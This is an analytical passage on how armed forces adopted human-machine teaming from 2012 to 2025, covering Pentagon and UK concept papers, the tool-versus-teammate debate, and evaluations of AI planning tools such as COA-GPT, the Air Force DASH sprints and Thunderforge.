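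## Armed forces adopt the language of teaming, and critics contest it, 2012 to 2024

While Cooke's group was studying simulated drone crews, defence officials in several countries began to describe their future forces as human-machine teams. The term entered official policy within a few years, although no experiment had yet shown a machine doing everything that a good crew member does. Under these policies, machines took on more tasks but people kept the authority to decide, except where a person would be too slow.

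### From levels of autonomy to a division of work

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) helped prepare the change. The board gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, and the Pentagon had asked it how the services could use autonomy more aggressively. Its task force found that the services were underusing software that already worked in laboratories, such as automatic landing, path planning and mission-planning aids.

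By then, many Pentagon-funded studies had produced scales of autonomy like Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. The task force recommended abandoning them, arguing that they focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator, and implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission.

The task force wanted designers to decide explicitly which mental work the computer would do and which the person would do, and to examine each design from three angles. The first is the level of command that the software helps, because a sensor operator, a section leader who replans the route and a mission commander who prepares for surprises need different things from it. The second is the phase of the mission, because the best division of work during a quiet transit may be wrong once a new target appears. The third is what the whole system loses when one part improves.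 A planner that finds the best route for expected conditions may fail badly in unexpected ones, and one that saves time by considering fewer possibilities may commit a staff to the wrong plan.

This framework divides tasks between people and computers without making them equals. The task force insisted that people supervise all autonomous systems at some level, and that the software contains the limits they have set on its decisions. It also wrote of allocating "responsibilities" to the computer, but in this context a responsibility is a task, such as monitoring fuel, and does not make the computer accountable for the result. By March 2015 the framework had reached the Pentagon's research planners, and *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing for industry, opened with it.

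A 2012 Pentagon directive required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the National Academies, this requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it in real time. The directive did not ban lethal autonomous weapons. A later Defense Science Board study stressed that developers could build them but would face a much more rigorous review, C4ISRNET (2016) reported.

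The directive was stricter about semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. If such a vehicle loses its link, it may pick only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. Jamming, which can cut the link, was one of the original reasons for giving machines more independence, so the directive ruled out independent target selection in the situation where it would be most useful.

Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, tried to reconcile shared decisions with human control. At the US Army Research Laboratory, they studied software agents that could generate courses of action, and wrote that such an agent is "always subordinate to its human supervisor", much as a soldier is to a commander. But they wanted agents to act without permission in some emergencies, for example to avoid a collision. They proposed agreeing beforehand who has precedence in each situation.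 When a missile approaches, for instance, the operator can overrule the software until a critical time limit, after which the defences act on their own. As with the F-16's collision system, the software has authority for only seconds, starting at a point people set in advance.

### The Third Offset

An offset strategy, in Pentagon usage, makes up for an opponent's strengths with better technology and new ways of organising forces. The United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s and on guided munitions from the 1970s. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, believed that Russia and China were close to matching American guided munitions. He told a European audience in London in September 2015 that the American response, a third offset strategy, would be based on "increased human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming", as Defense News (2015) reported.

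That December, Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, divided the strategy into five categories of technology:

- Learning machines would find patterns in large amounts of data and respond to missiles and cyber-attacks faster than people can.
- Human-machine collaboration meant software that helps people make better decisions. Work's example was the F-35 pilot's helmet, which combines information from all around the aircraft into one display.
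- Assisted human operations covered aids such as wearable electronics and perhaps exoskeletons, which he compared to the lane-departure warning in a car.
- Human-machine combat teaming meant people and uncrewed vehicles operating together, as the Apache helicopter and the Gray Eagle drone already did.
- Semi-autonomous weapons, linked by a network, would keep working under cyber-attack and jamming.

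"Teaming" in this scheme mostly concerned vehicles. Software for mission planning belonged under "collaboration", where its role was to help a human decision-maker.

Work used a missile attack on a group of ships to illustrate how the categories would fit together. One of seven missiles flies high to watch how the ships defend themselves, and it detects something that is not in its library. It reports this over the network to a learning machine, which suggests a response. The mission commander decides what to do with this advice, then adjusts the next salvo and has the missiles' software changed before launch.

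Work also said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but added that a force under attack "at machine speeds" needs a machine to protect it. His example was Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where incoming rockets will land and does not fire at those that will hit open ground. The two positions are compatible if the machine shoots only at rockets, but harder to reconcile if it also shoots at aircraft with people inside. Work did not say how far the exception would extend.

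Work presented the strategy as something to test. He acknowledged that the experts who believed AI had reached a turning point could not prove it scientifically, and he expected the next budget to include $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations. In 2016 he still described the strategy as a hypothesis, according to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016).

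### What the chess story can support

Work often told a story about chess to support the idea of human-machine collaboration. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Eight years later, two amateurs with three computers beat both the grandmasters and the machines in a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Freedberg (2015), in *Centaur Army*, reported that Work told this story in November 2015 and noted that chess players call a human and computer who play together a "centaur".

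The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) relies on the same tournament and quotes Kasparov's conclusion that weak players with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer and strong players who had a machine but a worse process.

One tournament is weak evidence for a defence strategy, especially as both sides in chess can see the whole board and agree on the rules. Work drew the usual lesson, that combining human strategic analysis with a computer's tactical skill is valuable, but it fits the result rather badly because the winners understood chess less well than the grandmasters they beat. Kasparov credited them with skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. This suggests that good procedures and practice with the software may matter more in a headquarters than the seniority of the officer using it.

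The result also depends on what chess computers could do in 2005. A human partner improves the outcome only while the person can add something the machine lacks. The ministry restricted its conclusions to "narrow" AI, which is built for particular tasks, and warned that they would no longer hold once a machine could do everything a human brain can. After that, the case for keeping people in charge will need an argument that does not depend on how well people perform.

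### The British concept note

The British note, JCN 1/18, is a concept paper meant to guide how the armed forces develop up to 2035. The UK Ministry of Defence promised that the right mix of people and machines would outperform opponents, increase the force's numbers cheaply and allow smaller headquarters. It argued that machines do best at tasks that people can reduce to clear rules, while people do best at judging ambiguous situations. For example, a soldier storming a building may have to decide whether the person ahead is a combatant or a child who has picked up a gun.

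The ministry wanted operators to be able to vary the degree of automation as conditions changed. They could leave a machine to itself on a low-risk task and take closer control when the situation became unclear. Alerts would have to reach them early enough for them to understand the problem before acting. The ministry rejected the approach of automating whatever is possible and leaving the rest to people, which it expected to produce cheap but fragile systems. Bainbridge had made a similar criticism of process control 35 years earlier.

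In the trials it cited from 2016, operators could handle four or five systems at once, provided that none needed concentrated attention. Flying one drone through difficult terrain took an operator's full attention, leaving the other systems unwatched. In other trials, operators controlled swarms of 80 or more drones when each swarm behaved like a single entity. The larger figure partly reflects how the drones were counted, since the operator was giving orders to one swarm.

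The note linked this to mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to choose how. Machines would similarly receive more or less freedom, but assessing risk would "remain a human responsibility". A machine would therefore differ from a lieutenant, who judges the risk of departing from the plan and can be held accountable for that decision. In the British scheme, both responsibilities stay with the people who set the machine's limits.

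A human can also keep formal authority without really making the decision. The ministry warned against software that filters information so that only one choice looks rational, which creates "the illusion of a human made decision". Suppose a planning program finds five routes for a convoy, discards four because of its own threat estimates, and shows the commander the fifth. The commander approves it, so formally the program only made a suggestion. But if the threat estimates were wrong, nobody in the headquarters had the information to notice. This problem is more serious for mission planning than for most weapons, because a planning staff's main product is the set of options it gives a commander.

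### "De facto team members" in the Australian Army

Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, made a bolder claim than the British note, at least in their title. The Australian Army had launched a strategy for robotic and autonomous systems in 2018, and its research centre funded their study of how well such plans suited the army's culture. They expected autonomous systems to become as integral to military operations as the soldiers beside them. They wrote that these systems would, in "a functional sense", stop being mere tools and become de facto team members.

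The words "functional" and "de facto" are important because an army can depend heavily on a machine without giving it any rank, as it already depends on radios. The prediction is thus about interdependence, with perhaps some agency, and does not include any transfer of authority to the machine. The paper did not represent official policy.

Neads and colleagues focused on the officers who would have to use the machines, interviewing 17 serving officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian. They argued that officers' shared beliefs affect both how useful a technology looks and how hard it is to introduce. The French Army of 1940 had tanks that were in many respects better than Germany's, but its officers doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out offensive operations, so they dismissed the kind of armoured warfare that defeated them. The example supports only the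 point that good equipment does not determine how an army will use it. It is a poor reason to assume that officers who doubt a new machine are repeating the French mistake, because scepticism about equipment that does not work is also part of military culture.

Neads and colleagues repeated the British ministry's observation that people's trust, as well as the technology, would limit what machines do. They and the ministry treated trust partly as something to build. For a planning staff, the risk of too much trust matters just as much, and training that simply makes officers comfortable with a program could increase automation bias.

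### What the vocabulary was useful for

The documents show that institutions found this language useful for reasons beyond its accuracy. The Defense Science Board wrote that the word "autonomy" made journalists and some military leaders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action, and that this was limiting adoption in some cases. It recommended thinking in terms of "human-system collaboration" instead. The board had sound technical reasons for this change, but the new language also made autonomy easier to accept. Autonomy was financially attractive too, because the board expected budgets to shrink and thought manpower savings might be an important benefit.

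Work was just as open about his choice of words. When people objected that the Third Offset was only about technology, he replied that this was why the strategy had "human machine" in its vocabulary. He predicted that authoritarian governments would distrust their own people and prefer full automation, whereas the United States would rely on the initiative of its troops. The phrase therefore also flattered the people whose support he needed. He told the same audience that the strategy had to survive changes of administration and would need Congress's cooperation. In a later speech, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he gave an assurance that the Pentagon was not trying to build Skynet, the hostile machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films.

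His prediction about authoritarian governments was convenient for this purpose, but his evidence for it was thin. He cited Soviet plans for automated strikes and a Russian general's remark about fully robotic units. Neither shows what China would do, and a democracy short of soldiers may also be tempted to automate.

In Britain the argument was about definitions. According to Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018), the Ministry of Defence had previously defined an autonomous weapon partly by its ability to understand "higher level intent and direction". This made it easy for the ministry to stand by its statement that it did not plan to develop lethal autonomous weapons, since a weapon had to understand its commander's intentions to count as autonomous. JCN 1/18 acknowledged that people use the word "autonomous" in very different ways, and that by some military uses even a landmine might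 qualify. Article 36, which campaigns on weapons, welcomed JCN 1/18 as a sign of flexibility, which it attributed to pressure from civil society and Parliament.

The UK Ministry of Defence also used "teaming" as a purchasing category. Its *Human Machine Teaming (HMT)* (2022) is a contract notice, and its *Human Machine Teaming* (2023) reopened a purchasing framework with the same name. Buying under this heading gives suppliers a reason to describe their products with it, whether or not those products coordinate with anyone. By May 2024, the centre that had produced JCN 1/18 was publishing work by Walker and Smeddle (2024), in *Decision-making*, on how "human-machine teamed decision-makers" make decisions. That phrase does not specify whether the machine is one of the decision-makers or only helps them.

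Jai Galliott, quoted by Neads and colleagues, rejected the claim that an arms race in semi-autonomous robots was inevitable. He thought the claim served to establish a "capability gap" and so justify adopting new technology in a hurry. His criticism applies more to the pace of adoption than to the idea of teaming, but the two usually appeared in the same strategy papers.

### The National Academies defend the word

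The Air Force commissioned the National Academies to examine the research on human-AI teaming. In its 2022 report, the committee was more cautious than the military strategies. It expected teams of people and AI to outperform either alone only if the people could predict what the AI would do, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its advice, and control it in time.

The committee drew on a NATO working group's list of conditions for meaningful human control. A person must have a real choice, be able to change the system's behaviour, have time to do so, understand the situation and be able to predict what the system will do. The commander who is shown only one convoy route can reject it, but lacks a real choice and probably an adequate understanding of the situation.

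The committee thought existing AI made a poor teammate, but it defended the word as a guide for research and design. It defined a team by the interdependence of its members. An AI system can qualify if it has some independence and if its work and its colleagues' work depend on each other. A rifle or a map is not a team member, however much a soldier relies on it, because it has no part in coordinating the work. People who separately report to one officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. The committee thought that designers who treated AI as a teammate would pay attention to mutual support and backup, and that this would matter more as the systems became more capable.

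That expectation is reasonable, but most of the evidence for it came from human teams. The committee did not show that designers build better systems when they think of them as teammates rather than tools. It also acknowledged that studies often tested an AI system alone and ignored how it supported others, that measures of team performance did not reflect fast, high-stakes operations, and that models could describe a human-AI team but not yet predict how well a particular combination would work.

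Two of the measures it proposed are simple enough to use in a headquarters. The first compares the time that an AI system needs to resolve an uncertainty with the time available:

time to resolve uncertainty ÷ time available for the decision

If a planning program needs 20 minutes to check whether a bridge is passable, and the commander must choose a route within 25, the ratio of the two times is 0.8. The committee wanted a ratio much less than 1, because here even a correct answer would leave the staff only five minutes to use it.

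The second is the over-promise rate:

situations in which the system falls short of expectations ÷ all relevant situations in which it takes part

A program that disappoints its users in 10 of 50 planning tasks has an over-promise rate of 20 per cent. Engineers can lower the rate by improving the program, but sellers can also lower it by promising less. The committee gave the example of an old-fashioned watch, which people trust because they expect it only to tell the time. The over-promise rate could help settle the dispute over the word "teammate", because if the word raises expectations, it will raise the rate even when the program has not changed.

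The committee also thought it highly unlikely that future generations of AI would handle unstructured military problems within the time available. It based that forecast on its judgement of systems trained for narrower work, before staffs began testing language models on courses of action.

### Tool or teammate

In 2021 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued against calling machines teammates, a case the National Academies committee summarised and then rejected. He asked whether designers could deliver what "teammate" suggests, or whether users would end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He preferred words such as "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves human goals and that people stay in control. Groom and Nass, and Klein and colleagues, had raised similar doubts earlier.

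The argument has three premises: that the name affects what people build and expect, that machines cannot do what the name implies, and that other names would convey the same benefits without the false impression. The committee conceded much of the second premise when it described the shortcomings of existing systems. The first premise has less support than it seems. In Nass's desert experiment, the shared evaluation influenced people and the team label did not, which suggests that how an organisation arranges work may mislead people more than the label does. But the experiment tested only users, so it does not show whether the label misleads designers.

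*Tools or Teammates?* (McCarthy, 2023) started an online discussion among human factors researchers in which the third premise came under attack. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University replied that calling a machine a tool is dangerous too, because it hides the machine's effect on its user's thinking. For example, a planning program that lists three routes and puts one at the top influences the choice, and an officer who thinks of the program as a kind of map may not notice. Rayo preferred to start from the joint activity and ask how people and machines would carry it out.

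Nancy Cooke defended "teammate" in the same discussion. She argued that the word means only that members with different roles depend on each other in pursuing a common goal, and does not imply that machines are human-like or in control. She suggested thinking of machines as members of another species. A search dog and its handler depend on each other, for example, but nobody expects the dog to command the search.

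Her reply answers the charge that teaming logically requires equal rank. It does less to show that the word is harmless, since people tend to misunderstand "teammate" and researchers must repeatedly explain what it does not mean. The comparison with dogs is also weaker when the machine writes fluent English. A bark is unlikely to make a handler think the dog has reasoned about the situation, but a well-written estimate of the enemy's plans can look like the work of a colleague who understands them.

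Christopher Miller, who had evaluated the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, offered a more practical defence. He wrote that people already treat complex machines as social partners, so designers should take this habit into account. He said that if he hits his thumb with a hammer he blames himself, but if a robot does something harmful he is more likely to blame the robot. He is probably right, but the habit could equally be something to design against, at least in a headquarters, where an officer who blames the program may stop examining his own decision to rely on it.

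Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University doubted that calling an agent a "teammate" or a "tool" helps. He thought it mattered more that people have an accurate idea of what a particular agent can do. As an example, he described introducing an uncle who has had a stroke by explaining that he understands everything but sometimes cannot find the right words. The listener then adjusts to the uncle without needing a general category for him. Likewise, an officer who knows that a planning program has no data on road repairs since Tuesday is better prepared than one who knows only the program's label.

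Despite their dispute, Shneiderman and his opponents both want people to keep authority, and neither side claims that current machines equal people in capability. They disagree about whether it is more dangerous to expect too much of the machine or to pay too little attention to how it affects the people who work with it. "Teammate" is probably a useful word for engineers, who know the definition and can work through its consequences. It is a worse word for contracts and speeches, which rarely define it.

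### Centaurs and minotaurs

Paul Scharre and his critics disagree about whether people will remain in charge, which Shneiderman and Cooke take for granted. Scharre, an American defence analyst, borrowed the term "centaur" from chess to describe teams in which people direct machines. Sparrow and Henschke (2023) set out his reasoning in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* before challenging it. Machines react quickly, handle large amounts of data and strike precisely, while people cope better with unexpected situations and moral judgements. A pair that combines these strengths should therefore beat either alone.

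His model was C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells with a radar-guided gun. It can find and engage targets by itself, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, which reduces the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. Scharre accepted that faster fighting might move the person from authorising to supervising, with the option to intervene. His argument is most vulnerable here, because the human half of the centaur contributes judgement, which takes time. If the fighting is too fast for that, the person can still be formally in charge but adds little to the result.

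Sparrow and Henschke predict that many teams will instead resemble the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. In their version, an AI system directs and people carry out its instructions. They give three main reasons:

1. AI is already better at the mental tasks of war than robots are at the physical ones.
2. AI is also improving faster than robotics, so commanders will find it easier to replace people who decide than people who climb, carry and repair.
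3. Machine direction will sometimes save soldiers' lives, by preventing friendly fire and reacting faster, which would give commanders an ethical reason to accept it.

They find early minotaurs in civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, software chooses where to store goods to save time, so workers could not find them without its instructions. The software tells them what to fetch and from where, and they do the physical work. Long-haul drivers increasingly follow routes that an algorithm chooses, while sensors report on their driving.

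The first premise is persuasive for land and naval forces. The British ministry had made the same point about physical tasks, noting that opening doors and climbing ladders come easily to soldiers but may be impossible for a robot. It disagreed about mental tasks, because it expected people to remain better at understanding context for a long time. Sparrow and Henschke reply that context often makes the decision easier. In some battles every enemy tank or submarine may be a lawful target, and existing AI can distinguish one from a civilian vehicle or vessel. This reply applies to some targeting decisions, but not to choosing between two objectives or deciding how many casualties a bridge is worth, which are the choices a planning staff prepares for its commander.

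The warehouse is also an easier setting than a battlefield. Amazon designs the building, decides where everything goes and faces no enemy trying to disrupt operations. A program that directs soldiers would have to work with incomplete and deliberately false information.

The third premise needs the most evidence, because it turns a prediction into a recommendation. Sparrow and Henschke expect machine direction to help prevent friendly fire, which it might do by keeping better track of where everyone is. But the Defense Science Board warned in 2012 that more autonomous systems bring new ways to fail, and that some of these had already led to deaths from friendly fire. It cited research on the Patriot air-defence missile. A commander would need more than the general argument to know whether a particular system prevents more of these deaths than it causes.

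Even if all three premises hold, the machine's authority in a minotaur is limited. Amazon's software directs a worker's day, but managers chose the software and set its targets. An army could work the same way. A general who used a planning program to coordinate ten companies would be leading a centaur, while a soldier in one of those companies who followed the program's route minute by minute would be part of a minotaur. The Army Research Laboratory's scheme for controlling many robots was similar, with software agents supervising other agents and a person at the top.

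Scharre and his critics may therefore both be right about the same force, but at different ranks. This case supports the Defense Science Board's earlier recommendation to examine the division of work separately at each level of command. Keeping a person at the top does not settle whether a captain may question a route that the program has sent him, or who will have the time and information to answer him.

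## AI that drafts courses of action, 2023 to 2025

The planning software of the 1990s could check a transport plan, or break down a task with a template that an expert had written, but a person still had to supply the idea. Language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, can write a plan for a mission described in ordinary English, even if nobody has prepared a template for that kind of mission. Software could now take part in the step of mission planning where staff officers invent the options.

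A planner that uses templates can combine only steps that its designers have declared possible. A language model, however, writes something that resembles a good plan without testing whether the fuel will last or the bridge will carry a tank, so the plan needs a separate check, such as a simulator, a short list of permitted commands or an officer who reads the result.

### A commander's assistant in a strategy game

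*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, which the two researchers built at the US Army Research Laboratory. They followed the same approach as in a similar program they had written for disaster relief in 2023. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo without further training and put everything specific to the task into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers.

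The standing part of the prompt had four ingredients:

- It gave the model a role, as assistant to a commander who would pick a favourite among its plans and revise it.
- It allowed two commands. One sends a unit to a point on the map and has it fight whatever it meets on the way, and the other sends it after a particular enemy unit.
- It included a few lines of doctrine, which name the forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones.
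- It set a format. Every plan needed a name, one command for each friendly unit, and an overview explaining why the plan was feasible, suited the objective, justified its risks and differed from the alternatives.

Army staffs apply the same tests to plans that people write. Here the model wrote the overview explaining the plan, so the overview was an argument for the plan and could not serve as a check on it.

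The rest of the prompt described the mission, which took place in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Altered siege tanks stood in for the Army's Abrams. Sixteen friendly units, mostly armour, had to cross a river with four bridges, destroy the enemy and take an objective in the far corner of the map. They faced seventeen enemy units, most of them in fixed positions covering the crossings. The prompt gave the coordinates of the bridges and the type and exact position of every unit on both sides, which is more than a real staff can expect to know about its enemy. A second version, which used a GPT-4 model that could process images, also received a satellite picture with the forces drawn on it.

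Even if each of the 16 units only had to pick one of the four bridges, there would be 4<sup>16</sup> possible assignments, or more than four billion. Without searching through these assignments, the model wrote a complete plan within seconds, using patterns from its training and the material in the prompt.

### Two rounds of feedback

The commander saw the plan as a short summary and a map, with blue arrows for movements and red arrows for attacks. If the commander asked for changes in plain English, the model would write a new version. Once the commander approved a plan, a program translated it into game commands and ran the battle several times. Each unit followed its opening command until the battle ended.

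For the evaluation, Goecks and Waytowich gave every plan the same two instructions as feedback. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scout to the northern bridge and split everything else except the aircraft into two groups that would advance on the enemy's two artillery units.

Together, these instructions gave all 16 units a task. They left the model little to decide except which group each of the remaining 13 units would join. Its higher scores after the feedback suggest that it could turn a commander's wishes into orders, which is useful in an assistant, but people supplied the ideas that raised the scores.

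### How well the plans did

The score for each battle followed a simple rule:

score = 10 × (units that cross a bridge + enemy units destroyed − retreats back over a bridge − own units lost)

If a plan gets 12 units across, destroys 11 enemy units and loses 6 friendly units, it scores 10 × (12 + 11 − 6) = 170. A plan that gets 12 across, destroys 8 and loses 3 also scores 170, though a commander would rarely consider the two results equal. As Goecks and Waytowich describe it, the rule also has no separate reward for taking the objective.

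Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and the researchers simulated each plan ten times. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so the ten battles for one plan tend to turn out alike. Each average therefore depends mainly on the five plans and provides less evidence than 50 independent battles would.

The researchers compared these scores with published results for programs that had learned the scenario by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with the score as the reward. The strongest of these programs started from a single human demonstration and trained on 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT with text alone and no feedback scored higher on average than any of them. The version that also received the picture only matched them until it got feedback.

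A human expert played the scenario 15 times, and the best version of COA-GPT had a mean score 3.4 per cent below the expert's. The expert also lost the fewest units and destroyed the most enemy units. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than any alternative, even after feedback. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, whereas the expert and the older programs gave new orders throughout the battle.

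That explanation is plausible, and it makes the model's near-equal score a good result. It also means that the experiment did not compare two plans, because the expert played in real time with a mouse and keyboard, and nobody asked the expert or a staff to write a single set of opening orders. The claim that COA-GPT is fast is based on a comparison with older programs that took a long time to train, so it does not show how much time a headquarters would save.

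The enemy was also unusually predictable. Its ground units drove to fixed positions and fired at whatever came within range, while its aviation flew a set patrol. A plan that beats such an enemy might fail against a commander who sees two columns heading for his artillery and moves it. Goecks and Waytowich listed a more realistic opponent as future work.

### The first two Air Force sprints

In 2025 the US Air Force tested planning tools with serving personnel in three experiments, each called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The service had divided the work of producing an executable plan into 13 steps, and each sprint focused on one function. Software developers watched or worked with battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, and had a week or two to write a tool for them.

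The first sprint took place in Las Vegas in April. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, describes the task as working out which actions toward something on the battlefield are possible, permissible and desirable. These could include attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and one military coding team built tools, and American and Canadian battle managers used them.

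The battle managers first worked through a scenario with only their usual equipment, then faced similar scenarios with the new tools. According to Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team in charge, people using the software took on average one-seventh as long to make decisions as they had without it. He also said the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

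Only the first of these results describes a mixed team. The other two are attributed to the software, so they do not show how many of its solutions the battle managers would have accepted. The unaided phase also came first, so participants had some practice before they used the tools. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a seven-fold change, but the service did not publish the number of participants or the error rates, which would help separate the effect of practice from that of the tools.

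The second sprint, in July, had the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. Six companies and one military team took part. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, with similar accuracy. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

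That is about 300 solutions for each problem, and somebody has to decide which to trust. If an officer took ten seconds to check each one, reviewing that hour's output would take nearly 17 hours. In practice, a crew would look only at the few options the software ranked highest, so the ranking would matter as much as the options.

Checking the software's plans is also hard. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the sprints, gave reporters another set of figures. The software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, and the people had produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the difference in speed at 400-fold. But Claude said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and their faults were subtle. For example, he told The War Zone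 for *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

An error like that can appear in an otherwise sensible plan, and an officer who does not know the weapon may approve the plan. The 400-fold figure measures only how fast the drafts were produced. If the staff needed two minutes to check each of the ten drafts, checking would take 20 minutes, four more than the people took to write their three.

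Claude blamed the short development schedule, which left too little time to build in every check, and the official account partly supports him. A single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. This suggests that developers could repair a fault quickly once they knew about it, but in wartime they would have to find it before an aircraft took off with the wrong weapon.

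### The third sprint and the 97 per cent

The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the most quoted figures. It concerned whole courses of action rather than single choices of weapon. Six companies and a military team brought tools, and British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians. Some of the problems were standard for an air force, such as planning a strike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their base. Others were more obscure, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

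Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported these results:

| | AI tools | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 97% (best tool only) | 48% |

According to the commentary site War on the Rocks, a plan is "viable and tactically valid" essentially if it could work within limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force. Such a plan can still be a poor choice if a better one was available or if it achieves something the commander does not much want.

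Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force pitted the companies' tools against military personnel. The official account contains no score for people and tools working together, which is a significant omission for an experiment with "human-machine teaming" in its name. If software alone reaches 97 per cent and people alone reach 48, a mixed team might do better than either by catching the last few bad plans, or worse than the software if tired officers changed good plans into bad ones.

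The 97 per cent figure is for one company's tool, while the 48 per cent is for human performance in general. Picking the best of several tools after seeing their results tends to exaggerate how good it is, because the top scorer has usually had some luck. The Air Force did not name the company or give its competitors' scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the typical tool did nearly as well or was closer to the human result.

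Before the experiment, all participants, human and software, received about 20 pages of material, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating particular targets. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, told Breaking Defense that the company had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narratives so that its software could use them. The "under a minute" figure excludes this human work. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to repeat part of it whenever new reports arrived in a different form.

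The organisers deliberately gave the human participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified approximations of the data and networks they knew. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered the new material under pressure, while the computer retained all of it. That is a real advantage, because people in wars also face unfamiliar problems under pressure. But the 48 per cent figure does not show how often an experienced joint staff would normally succeed.

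Several things that complicate real planning were missing or simplified. The simulation could not fully represent the weather, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, such as an airfield closure. The fault that Claude had described in the second sprint concerned cloud, so it is unclear whether the tools had overcome it. The organisers watched for hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, and reported none. The briefing material provided a fixed and verified set of documents, and tying a model to such a set is a well-known way to reduce hallucinations.

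First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who had begun as a sceptic, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She was estimating how complete those drafts were, which is consistent with the 97 per cent figure because that counts plans that could work. Such drafts can save a great deal of time, but someone who understands the problem still has to finish them.

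Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and none could replace human planners on its own. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reported that a larger experiment in May 2026 tried to combine several tools. That July, Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, quoted Ohlund as saying that early trends again pointed to faster decisions. The analysis was still under way at the time.

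The third sprint provides evidence about whether AI can equal people's capability in a single step of planning. At least one program produced workable plans more reliably than the people present when given prepared data and unfamiliar problems. None of the published figures measure initiative, and people made the final decisions throughout.

### Thunderforge and its critics made of software

Thunderforge is meant for larger headquarters and longer plans. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, hired Scale AI to build it for an undisclosed sum. The first users were to be the American headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe. Defense One (2025) reported that the system would help them develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments. According to Breaking Defense (2025), it combines language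 models from Scale AI and Microsoft with Lattice, a data-sharing system from the defence company Anduril.

Unlike COA-GPT, which used one model to write a plan, Thunderforge uses several agents to criticise one. According to the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, as reproduced in part in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, the agents examine a war plan from the viewpoint of different military domains, run their analyses in parallel and flag weaknesses that the human planners have overlooked. If the plan is to land troops on an island, for example, one agent might point out that the air cover depends on tanker aircraft already assigned elsewhere, and another that the port may be too slow to unload the ships in time.

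Sycara and Lewis included this critic's role under equal team membership in 2004. The designers of the Pilot's Associate had avoided it because pilots disliked the idea of software correcting their reasoning. Military staff may accept it more readily, since they normally criticise plans before the commander sees them and nobody has to act on an objection within seconds.

Several critics are better than one only to the extent that they miss different flaws. Suppose that each agent has a 20 per cent chance of missing a particular flaw. If three agents err independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If all three run on the same language model and share its blind spot, the chance stays close to 20 per cent, even though the staff receives three reassuring reports instead of one. Running some agents on one supplier's model and the rest on another's could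 help, provided that the two models had different weaknesses.

The Indo-Pacific headquarters quickly brought the technology into its exercises. In May 2025, an official there told Defense One (2025) that the next phase of Pacific Sentry, an exercise that helps certify the command's forces for combat, would combine reasoning models with Thunderforge to simulate and assess courses of action. The command tested some of Thunderforge's abilities in a tabletop exercise that June, when the project was still at an early stage. Neither the announced use nor the early test shows whether the agents improved plans.

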